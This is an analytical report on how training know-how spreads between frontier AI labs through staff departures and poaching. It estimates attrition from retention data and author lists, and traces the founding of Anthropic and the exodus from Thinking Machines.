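# Staff turnover and poaching between frontier AI labs: how knowledge of training spreads

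## What a departing employee can carry

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for skilled staff as hard as they compete for customers, and much of their hiring is poaching, which means recruiting from competitors. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described the result as a single, tightly connected ecosystem in which companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model runs through OpenAI, which itself drew most heavily on Google Brain, an earlier research group at Google.

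People who change jobs take knowledge with them, and innovation researchers call the new employer's benefit "learning by hiring". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews studies that give direct evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have it. Those studies concern industry in general and don't establish what one person leaving an AI lab can take. The answer affects how long a lab can keep a discovery from its competitors and whether anyone could hide a training run from inspectors under an international agreement.

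### How a frontier model is made, and who sees it

A training run is the computation that produces a model, plus the preparation before it and the tuning after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Engineers and data workers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates and unwanted content. During pre-training, the next stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

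Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training refines it, partly by further training on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less computation but much more labour. Developers alternate between tuning the model and evaluating it until they are satisfied with the test results. Since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. Post-training staff therefore know more of what a rival would want to learn than they did a few years ago.

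Labs publish little about who works on what, but the stages of training suggest a rough division of knowledge. The data team knows what went into the training data and what was discarded. Pre-training engineers know the architecture (the model's internal design), the settings, the number of chips and how the run is going from day to day. Post-training staff know the reward methods and the order of the tuning steps. Evaluators know how good the model is, though perhaps not why. Managers and a few senior researchers have an overview of every stage.

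Labs can deliberately limit what each employee sees. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, relayed a Financial Times account of "information tenting" at OpenAI, a policy that restricts which employees may see sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only designated team members could discuss the project in shared offices. Under such a policy, two engineers with the same job title can leave with very different knowledge.

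### Four kinds of training knowledge

Training knowledge is everything a person knows that would help someone build, copy or detect a training run. Its four kinds are facts about the run, the recipe, tacit knowledge and artefacts.

A departing employee can easily remember that a training run exists, how large it is, when it began and what it is for. A journalist would want these facts most. A rival could use them to time a product launch, though not to build anything, and a foreign government would learn how far along a competitor is. The facts lose most of their commercial value when the lab announces the model. They stay useful to an inspector much longer, because a run that broke an agreement last year is still a breach.

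The recipe is the set of specific choices behind a model, such as the data mixture, the architecture, the settings and the order of training stages. An engineer can remember the main choices and the cleverest tricks, but is unlikely to remember the whole configuration. Rival labs want the recipe badly, and so would a government with labs of its own to help, though a journalist could do little with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) counts research ideas and model weights as the core sensitive information in AI. It gives the example of a researcher at an American company who visits an adversarial country, where officials won't let the researcher leave without sharing those ideas. Labs used to publish many such findings. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), commercial interest now keeps more and more of them unpublished, and protecting them is probably more neglected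 than protecting weights.

A secret training recipe loses its value as other labs find their own ways to cut costs. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, roughly estimated that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence falls by a factor of about four each year (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations). At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $25 million in a year. A secret technique that halves the cost of training would therefore put its owner six months ahead, because the field halves the cost in six months anyway. A technique that saves a tenth would be worth about four weeks. This is one executive's estimate, and if progress has sped up since then, recipes lose their value sooner.

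Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that a person has but cannot fully write down. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compared it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. In a training run, it might be a sense of whether a wobble in the error curve will pass or the team should restart from yesterday's saved copy. It also includes the memory of what a team tried and failed at, though much of that can be put into words. "We tested that at scale and it broke" takes seconds to say and may save the listener months. Tacit knowledge always leaves with the person, and it probably stays useful longer than any particular recipe, because judgment about large runs carries over to the next architecture. But a rival or a foreign programme has to employ the person to benefit from it, and a journalist cannot publish it.

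Artefacts are things a person can copy, such as source code, weights, datasets and internal documents. Apart from short fragments of code, they are too large to memorise, so a person has to download them, photograph them or copy them to a drive, and each of these can leave a trace. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the potential value of a model's weights in the billions of dollars and ranks insiders among the most significant risks for their theft. Weights lose much of that value once better models are on sale, while the code that keeps thousands of chips working together stays useful for longer. A foreign government would want all of these artefacts. A rival company would too, but it would run a serious legal risk in using them because trade-secret law applies most easily to copied files. A journalist would want documents as proof. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), at least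 two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. OpenAI's response included biometric access controls and keeping internal systems offline by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which drew on the same Financial Times account.

### An engineer who resigns halfway through

Suppose a lab plans a 90-day pre-training run on 100,000 chips, and one of its pre-training engineers resigns on day 45 without copying anything.

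The engineer knows that the run exists, roughly where it is, how big it is and when it should finish. This information is at its most valuable now, because somebody still has 45 days to act on it. The lab can cancel the engineer's badge and password, but it can't easily make the information false, because changing the architecture mid-run generally means starting again.

An engineer who leaves before the model has been post-trained knows the lab's recipe but not whether it works, because the evaluations that matter are still weeks away. A rival who heard the whole plan would benefit from learning what a competent competitor thought worth a very large sum of money, but would have to find out for itself whether the plan works. A colleague who leaves after release takes less news but a much better recipe. Delay also reduces the value of what the engineer knows. If six months pass before the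 engineer is doing useful work elsewhere, the cost of matching the old lab's starting point has already halved, on Amodei's figure.

The engineer still takes away experience of the faults in the run's first 45 days, the fixes, and the small trial runs beforehand that led the team to drop other designs. None of this depends on how the run ends. The old lab loses the use of that experience the day the engineer leaves, and Axios lists interrupted projects among the drawbacks of frequent departures.

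### Evidence that written instructions are not enough

The classic study of how a technical skill spreads is Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which is about a laser. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had built a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, after keeping it classified for two years. The laser was small and cheap, with parts costing £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members about where they had learned how.

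Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and people who moved between them. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge Collins mapped, four involved someone spending a long period at another laboratory. Every laboratory that taught the skill had its own working laser. Twice, respondents described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

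Attempts often failed because the experts did not know which details mattered. One laser design called for electrodes in a precise mathematical shape, and the source laboratory gave the impression that the tolerances were tight. One group could not get the machining right and gave up. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. In another case, success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. Scientists who felt they were competing also concealed information deliberately. They answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so the visitor had to know what to ask. Collins conceded that a new experimental field suits this argument unusually well. Eight of the twelve transfers needed only contact, without anyone staying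 for long.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) extends the argument to a much larger project, building the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers decided to copy it. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and that the Soviet team had to repeat the calculations and experiments.

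Britain's case is closer to that of staff leaving a lab, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind when the collaboration ended, so they helped to compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, because none had done that job, and the British bomb took five years.

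It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to missing tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, which is slow regardless of expertise, and the British programme struggled to get skilled staff from other parts of government. MacKenzie acknowledges these confounders and does not estimate how long design alone would take. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that those who had a diagram or a manual still had to do most of the work.

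### A few lines of code

Amodei gave a very different picture in the same conversation, which The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) dates to 11 March 2025. He said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and added that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding.

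Amodei gave no example and did not explain the sum. He was also asking the American government to help defend companies like his against industrial espionage, which gave him a reason to stress how easily such secrets could get out. Still, the arithmetic is plausible. If a training run uses $500 million of computation, a change that cuts the computation needed by a fifth saves $100 million, and that change may be a single formula. Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, so he is well placed to know whether such formulas exist.

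If Amodei is right about most of the knowledge that matters, one departing employee can pass it on in an afternoon, and the new employer's next training run will benefit. A job interview may even be enough, without a hire. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI on roughly that theory, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. If the laser and bomb cases are a better guide, one departing employee transfers little. The new employer would learn slowly, over months of shared work, and would do better to hire several people who between them had done all the jobs.

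MacKenzie argues that explicit instructions always have gaps, but that recipients can fill them if they share the same or a similar technical culture with the writers. Frontier labs do, because they have trained one another's staff for years. Software, unlike electrodes, can also be copied exactly. A few lines of code therefore probably help another frontier lab a lot but do little for a newcomer that has never kept 100,000 chips running for three months. The newcomer lacks the skill and has to hire people who have it.

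### Why this matters for an AI agreement

Suppose governments agreed to limit large training runs and one party hid a run from inspectors entitled to know about it. The dispute between Collins and Amodei would hardly matter to those inspectors, because they would need only the facts about the run and would not have to reproduce the model. Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge for a departing employee to carry, and passing them on takes no skill.

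An organisation can watch its employees, pay them and restrict what they see. After they leave, it can rely only on legal threats and any remaining loyalty, so every former employee is a possible source of leaks. Restricting information to a small team helps protect the training recipe, but it is less effective at hiding the existence of a training run, because the people who install the chips, supply the power and clean the data will know that something very large is under way even if nobody tells them what it is for.

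## How many people leave during and after a training run

Anyone who wants to keep a training run secret has to account for the people who leave before it ends and in the year after. Frontier labs rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders have estimated them from public job histories. Much of the press coverage relies on two datasets. SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, published retention figures in May 2025, and Zeki Data, a British data company, counted arrivals and departures in August 2026. Neither company set out to follow a training team, but their figures imply that a training staff of 300 would lose between 7 and 32 people in six months.

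### SignalFire's retention figures

SignalFire (2025) calculated that 80% of Anthropic's new hires were still at the company two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures come from LinkedIn profiles, which SignalFire collects in a database of more than 650 million people. The firm left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new.

The people counted in these percentages were hired in a calmer job market. According to Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, the Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023. Press accounts sometimes confused these dates. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, applied the 80% figure to employees hired over the last two years, which makes it seem much more recent than it is. The Anthropic group's two-year retention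 period had already ended by the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering researchers enormous pay packages.

Anthropic's 80% also comes from a small group. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put OpenAI's headcount at 375 in February 2023 and Anthropic's at 85 at the start of that year, so the 80% describes something like a hundred people. In a group that size, chance alone could move the result by eight points either way, which makes the two-point lead over DeepMind meaningless, though the 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably meaningful.

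SignalFire counted everyone at each company, including recruiters and lawyers. A later report, SignalFire (2026), found that human resources and recruiting make up 9.2% of staff at the frontier labs, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%. Together that is about one employee in six, before counting sales or marketing. Engineers seem to stay longer than most of their colleagues. At 12 large technology companies, about 9% of engineers left, presumably per year, against about 13% of sales and design staff. If the labs follow the same pattern, a whole-company figure overstates how many training staff leave. But they may not, because rivals offer some researchers millions of dollars to move and rarely do the same for accountants. Meta's figure is the least useful of the four. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately, so the 64% describes a company that mostly runs social networks and that laid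 off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023.

Relying on LinkedIn probably makes retention look better than it is, because people update their own profiles and can list a former employer for months after leaving. Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly moved from Anthropic to Meta without changing their public profiles. SignalFire also has a commercial interest in the results, because it promotes the database to founders it hopes to invest in and a surprising ranking of employers is good publicity. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't check them because the database is proprietary.

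No newer retention figures have replaced these. In January 2026 SignalFire was still quoting the 80% figure for Anthropic, and its June 2026 report describes the organisation charts of six frontier labs but gives no retention figure for any of them.

### From retention to leavers

Two-year retention has to be converted before it can describe a training run, which lasts months. The simplest assumption is that every employee has the same chance of leaving in any given month, however long they have been there. Call two-year retention R, and let s be the share of staff who stay through one month. After 24 months the share remaining is s multiplied by itself 24 times, so s²⁴ = R. After m months, the share remaining is R^(m/24), and the share who have left is

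1 − R^(m/24).

Just under 1% of staff leave Anthropic each month (R = 0.80), and about 1.7% leave OpenAI (R = 0.67). The table applies the formula to an illustrative training staff of 300. The last column gives the chance that all members of a 20-person core team are still there after six months. For one person that chance is R^(6/24), the fourth root of R, so for twenty people who decide independently it is R⁵.

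| Company | Two-year retention | Leaving per year | Leavers from 300 in 3 months | In 6 months | In 18 months | Chance that none of 20 leaves in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% | 8 | 16 | 46 | 32.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% | 9 | 18 | 51 | 28.9% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% | 15 | 29 | 78 | 13.5% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% | 16 | 32 | 85 | 10.7% |

Three months is about the length of the 90-day pre-training run in the earlier example, so a lab with 300 people on such a run should expect 8 to 16 resignations before it finishes. Six months allows for some preparation and post-training, and eighteen months also covers the following year. A small team is much less likely to lose anyone, but even at Anthropic's rate, a team of 20 is twice as likely to lose somebody in six months as to lose nobody.

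These figures may overstate turnover on a team of veterans. Meta's 64% two-year retention is equivalent to losing 20% of staff a year, more than double the 9% SignalFire later found among engineers at 12 large companies, including Meta. Layoffs and the mix of jobs explain part of the gap. SignalFire's retention figures also cover employees' first two years, and in most workplaces new hires are more likely to leave than longer-serving staff.

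### What a hiring ratio can and cannot show

Zeki's dataset focuses more closely on the people who train models. According to Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and people in similar roles at ten companies. It left out interns, customer-facing and non-technical staff, managers and executives. The omission of managers and executives matters because managers are most likely to have seen every stage of a training run.

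In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026.

The ratio depends as much on hiring as on leaving, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic is eleven times better than DeepMind at keeping people. Two labs that each have 100 researchers and lose five in a year have the same attrition. But if one hires 110 people and the other hires 10, their ratios of hires to departures are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1.

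SignalFire's own work provides an example of retention being confused with headcount growth. In May 2025, it reported that Meta had the lowest retention of the four companies. In August 2025, it reported that Meta had gained two engineers for each one who left, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) praised the company for this. Both findings can be true, since a company can lose people quickly and replace them even faster. Semafor added that Anthropic's and OpenAI's retention is hard to assess because of their short histories.

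SignalFire's most quoted ratios are even further from an attrition rate, because they cover only moves between two companies. Engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. These ratios don't show how many people moved, since 8 to 1 could mean eight departures and one arrival, or 80 and ten. The companies' sizes may also explain part of the imbalance. In late 2023, by Pasricha's figures, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. If every employee at both had been equally likely to switch, OpenAI would still have lost about 2.6 people to Anthropic for each one it gained. SignalFire doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

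Arrivals and departures can still yield an attrition rate if the growth of the workforce is also known. Let H be the headcount at the start of the year, A the arrivals and D the departures. Growth g is (A − D)/H, and the ratio r is A/D. Substituting rD for A gives g = D(r − 1)/H, and therefore

D/H = g/(r − 1).

Zeki put the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. That implies that about 7% of the starting headcount leaves Anthropic each year (1.52/21) and about 21% leaves OpenAI (0.97/4.7). SignalFire's retention figures imply annual departure rates of 11% and 18%. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, given how little the methods have in common.

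SignalFire's figures are less suited to estimating losses from a fixed team when a company is growing quickly. A company that more than doubles in a year has many more people who could leave in December than in January, and some of its leavers weren't there in January. Measured against average headcount over the year, and assuming steady growth, the annual rates drop to about 4% at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI, which are fairer numbers for a fixed team. At those rates, a training staff of 300 would lose about 7 people in six months at Anthropic and about 21 at OpenAI, compared with 16 and 29 using SignalFire's figures.

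The two inputs also cover different periods. The growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025 alone. This mismatch can change the result substantially. DeepMind's staff grew by 27% a year, which implies that about 2.5% of its researchers leave each year if the old ratio of 12 to 1 is used, and 27% if the recent ratio of 2 to 1 is used. Neither is a usable estimate, and the formula becomes more sensitive to errors in its inputs as the ratio approaches 1.

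Anthropic's result is less sensitive to errors in the growth rate, because that rate is divided by 21. The company had about 2,300 employees in December 2025, up from around 500 in late 2023, according to Fortune (2025). That is growth of 114% a year. Pasricha's count for late 2023 was 300, which would make it 177%. Departures come out at about 5% of starting headcount using Fortune's count and 8% using Pasricha's. These headcounts include non-technical staff, so they are only a rough check on Zeki.

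In November 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for roughly nine months, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Fast growth also explains this figure. A company growing by 152% a year doubles in nine months, so half of its staff would have arrived in that time even if nobody had ever left. Kedrosky worked from the company's age and growth, without staff records, so his estimate adds no independent evidence about attrition.

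### Counting names on papers

Technical papers list the people who built a system. Anyone can look up where those people are now, so this method doesn't rely on company-wide figures or require converting ratios.

Zeki did this for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Of the 29 named authors it counted on the 2021 paper, 13 had left by August 2026. With 16 remaining after just over five years, the constant-risk formula gives about 11% a year, almost exactly what SignalFire's figure for DeepMind implies. But people didn't leave at a steady rate. The team's leader, John Jumper, and two colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic around the summer of 2026. Without those three departures, the rate would have been 8%. The count also doesn't include moves within DeepMind, which had shifted most of the paper's authors to other projects in the preceding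 year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Nolan.

The first Llama paper introduced Meta's family of language models in February 2023. Jackson reported in August 2025 that only three of its 14 authors still worked at Meta. That is a loss of about 46% a year, more than twice the rate that SignalFire's figure implies for Meta as a whole. At that pace, a core group of 14 would lose nearly four people in six months. Fourteen people is a tiny sample, and journalists counted these authors because so many had left. Still, the case suggests that a company's average may not apply to its best-known researchers, whom competitors can find by reading the author list.

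DeepSeek's technical reports put an asterisk beside the name of anyone who has since left the team, which makes departures easier to count. Three of the reports span eighteen months: *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The lists are alphabetical by first name, and the table counts research and engineering staff whose first names begin with A to L.

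| Report | Names from A to L | Marked as departed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 48 | 7 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 71 | 6 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | 89 | 8 | 9% |

Roughly one contributor in ten had left by the time the model's report was published. This figure isn't a turnover rate, because the lists don't give leaving dates and some people keep both their credit and their asterisk from one report to the next. Tracking the same people through all three reports works better.

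In December 2024, 41 of the 48 people had no asterisk. Of those 41, three had one a year later and six had one by June 2026. That is 15% in eighteen months, which is also what the formula gives for Anthropic's 80% retention. Two or three others had dropped off the list without getting an asterisk, and may have left or worked on something else. If they all left, the figure could be as high as 22%, still below the 26% calculated from OpenAI's retention.

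In the larger group in the December 2025 report, 65 people had no asterisk, the mark for someone who has left. Six months later, five of them had one. That is 8%, equivalent to 23 people from a staff of 300, and it falls in the middle of the 16 to 29 that SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek hires in a different labour market from the American labs, so this agreement may be partly luck. But its lists name the people who built the model, and they don't depend on anyone updating a LinkedIn profile.

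DeepSeek's departures may also have sped up. Three of 41 people left during 2025, and then five of 65 left in half a year. With counts this small, the change could easily be due to chance.

### Whether people leave at a steady rate

The constant-risk formula spreads departures evenly over time, but people have reasons to leave in a particular month, and most of the recorded reasons involve money.

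Technology companies usually pay employees partly in stock that vests, meaning they come to own it in instalments over several years, often with none in the first year. Employees who resign just before an instalment lose it, so departures should cluster just after one. But Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, which staff could sometimes turn into cash within months. A researcher on such terms can leave early and lose little money.

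Stock in a private company has the opposite effect, because employees often can't sell it until the company lists on an exchange. In January 2026 Fortune noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about listing within a year or two. Anthropic's employees therefore had a reason to stay through the period covered by its 22-to-1 ratio. DeepMind's parent company listed long ago, and DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly for the chance to own stock in a rival before it listed.

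That reason to wait is now weakening. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at well above their $83 offer price. Staff at newly listed companies usually can't sell all their shares at once, so if the listing sets off a wave of departures, it will probably come in 2027. A low attrition rate from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to attrition in 2027.

Employers can also pay people to stay for a set time. Nolan wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and equity increases of $20 million or more, to stop staff joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. A lab could time such payments to the end of a training run, and for a small team they would cost little compared with the computation. A noncompete, which DeepMind reportedly uses for some researchers, delays the new job but does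 not prevent the resignation.

The evidence that people wait for a release and then leave is much weaker. *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, linked two departures from OpenAI to the troubled weeks around the release of GPT-6.2 on 18 November. The physicist Xi Yin didn't wait for the release, announcing the move on 3 November, only about five months after news of the hiring. Wang Ruochen, who had worked on OpenAI's voice product and base models, left too, and the exit became public a week after the release. Two departures from a company of that size are too few to show a pattern.

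DeepSeek's lists are a small counterexample. Daya Guo and Haowei Zhang were core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Neither had an asterisk marking them as departed in December 2025, but both did by June 2026, so they stayed for most of a year after R1's success.

Departures come in clusters. Google lost Jumper and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, within a day of each other in June 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described a flurry of exits across the major labs that week. In August four senior people left Google together to found a company. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that researchers who started their own companies were "bringing some of their friends with them".

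When departures cluster, the average number of people who leave stays the same, but a training run is more likely to finish without losing anyone. If people left a team of 20 only in groups of three, departures would happen a third as often, and the chance that nobody leaves in six months would rise from 33% to 69% at Anthropic's rate and from 13.5% to 51% at OpenAI's. But when the team did lose people, it would lose three at once, and together they might know most of the training recipe.

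The lab would benefit in a similar way if staff tended to wait for the end of a run before leaving. Suppose the eighteen-month totals are the same as before, but staff are half as likely to leave in any month of a six-month run as in any month afterwards. A staff of 300 would then lose 10 people during the run at Anthropic's rate, instead of 16, and 17 at OpenAI's, instead of 29. Another 36 people at Anthropic's rate, or 60 at OpenAI's, would leave in the following year, knowing whether the recipe had worked.

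## Teams that leave together: Anthropic and Thinking Machines

Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab both began as groups of OpenAI staff who left together. Dario Amodei and several colleagues started Anthropic in early 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025. Within seventeen months it had lost four of its six co-founders, three of whom returned to OpenAI.

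### The GPT-3 researchers who founded Anthropic

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving and that a handful of colleagues would join his next project. Anthropic has seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, OpenAI's most important model at the time, which has 175 billion weights. Five of the paper's 31 authors co-founded Anthropic, and three more, Benjamin Mann, Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan, were working there by the end of 2021.

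The paper lists Amodei, Brown, Mann and Nick Ryder as running the pre-training experiments. Of the four, only Ryder stayed at OpenAI. Mann also helped collect and filter the training data, and Kaplan and McCandlish predicted how much a larger model would gain. Scott Gray, who wrote the fast low-level code for the chips, stayed at OpenAI. Like the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos, Anthropic's founders had gaps in their experience, but they had done most of the central jobs.

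### How much OpenAI had already published

Half of the ten authors of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) also went to Anthropic. The paper reports that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as the computation used in training grows. With L for loss and C for computation, the relationship is roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Cutting the loss by 5% therefore takes about 2.8 times as much computation ((1/0.95)^20). That is expensive, but a lab that trusts the formula can estimate the gain before spending the money. OpenAI published the formula eleven months before Amodei left.

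The GPT-3 paper also disclosed much of the training recipe, including the number of layers, the learning rates and each dataset's share of the training data. OpenAI kept the training code, the weights and the cleaned data private. Its researchers had published the basic method of tuning a language model on human ratings, in papers that Amodei co-wrote.

Other companies made use of this. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released a model with 178 billion weights in August 2021, fifteen months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta trained one with 175 billion and published it in May 2022, along with the team's logbook. Hardware failures had forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and Meta's engineers learned to cope with them on the job. Their model roughly matched GPT-3.

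Anthropic's first large model was smaller than GPT-3. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a model with 52 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Anthropic's model took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations and GPT-3 about 3.2 × 10²³. A year after leaving, people who had trained GPT-3 had therefore trained a model with about 40% of its computation, while an unconnected start-up had matched GPT-3's size. Anthropic wanted the model for safety research and may not have needed a bigger one, but nothing here suggests that the founders' private knowledge put them far ahead of people who had read the papers.

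Part of the recipe was also wrong. The scaling-laws paper advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model and relatively little on more data. In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. DeepMind published this correction, so Anthropic's founders could read it at the same time as everyone else.

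### What money and computing power supplied

Anthropic released its first public model, Claude, on 14 March 2023, about 26 months after its founding. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 the same day. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, so it needed less than 26 months to build a usable product. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, about 38 months after the founding, was the first Anthropic model to beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests Anthropic reported.

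Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, and in late 2023 Amazon and Google pledged up to $6 billion between them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic's first funding round would have paid for about one such training run, with little left for salaries. The founders could not have caught up with GPT-4 on their 2021 budget, however much they remembered from OpenAI.

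But investors provided that first $124 million before there was a product, presumably because of the founders' expertise, so it is hard to separate the effects of expertise and money. AI21 fell behind after 2021, which could be because it lacked the GPT-3 researchers or because it lacked Anthropic's later budgets.

The founders' most lasting asset was probably tacit knowledge, such as how to design small trials that predict how a large run will behave. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of taking code or weights. All seven co-founders were still at Anthropic four years later, and the company as a whole retained staff better than the other three companies SignalFire compared.

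### Thinking Machines loses its founders

Murati took about 20 colleagues from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. They knew a much later generation of models than Anthropic's founders had. Barret Zoph, the new lab's chief technology officer, had managed OpenAI's post-training team day to day, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, says on his website that he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3.

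Thinking Machines also raised money faster than Anthropic. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, put the lab's July 2025 funding at about $2 billion, sixteen times Anthropic's first round. In October 2025 the lab released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other developers' open models. In the months before July 2026, its staff were still rushing to release Inkling, its first model with downloadable weights. That pace isn't slow compared with Anthropic's, which had released no model seventeen months after its founding.

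Keeping people was much harder. By May 2026, 13 of the 42 founding team members had left, according to Business Insider (2026), which checked LinkedIn profiles and spoke to four sources. Over fifteen months, that is a loss of about 26% a year, compared with the 18% SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI. The table lists the departures the press has reported by name.

| Person | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|
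| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder | October 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph, co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz, co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Sam Schoenholz | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lia Guy | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Ian O'Connell | January 2026 | Not reported |
| Joshua Gross | March 2026 | Meta |
| Devendra Chaplot | March 2026 | xAI |
| Lilian Weng, co-founder | July 2026 | OpenAI |

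Meta had hired five founding members by April, including Tulloch and Gross, according to TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Meta had reportedly first offered about $1 billion for the whole company, but Murati refused.

Pay was a large part of why people left Thinking Machines. Some offers to founding members ran well into nine figures, and many staff had just completed their first year, when they received their first stock. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people were getting "insane packages to return to OpenAI". The same researcher mentioned frustration about the product's direction. A young lab may also struggle to get enough chips. Anthropic's founders faced nothing like these offers in 2021, so it cost much less to keep them loyal.

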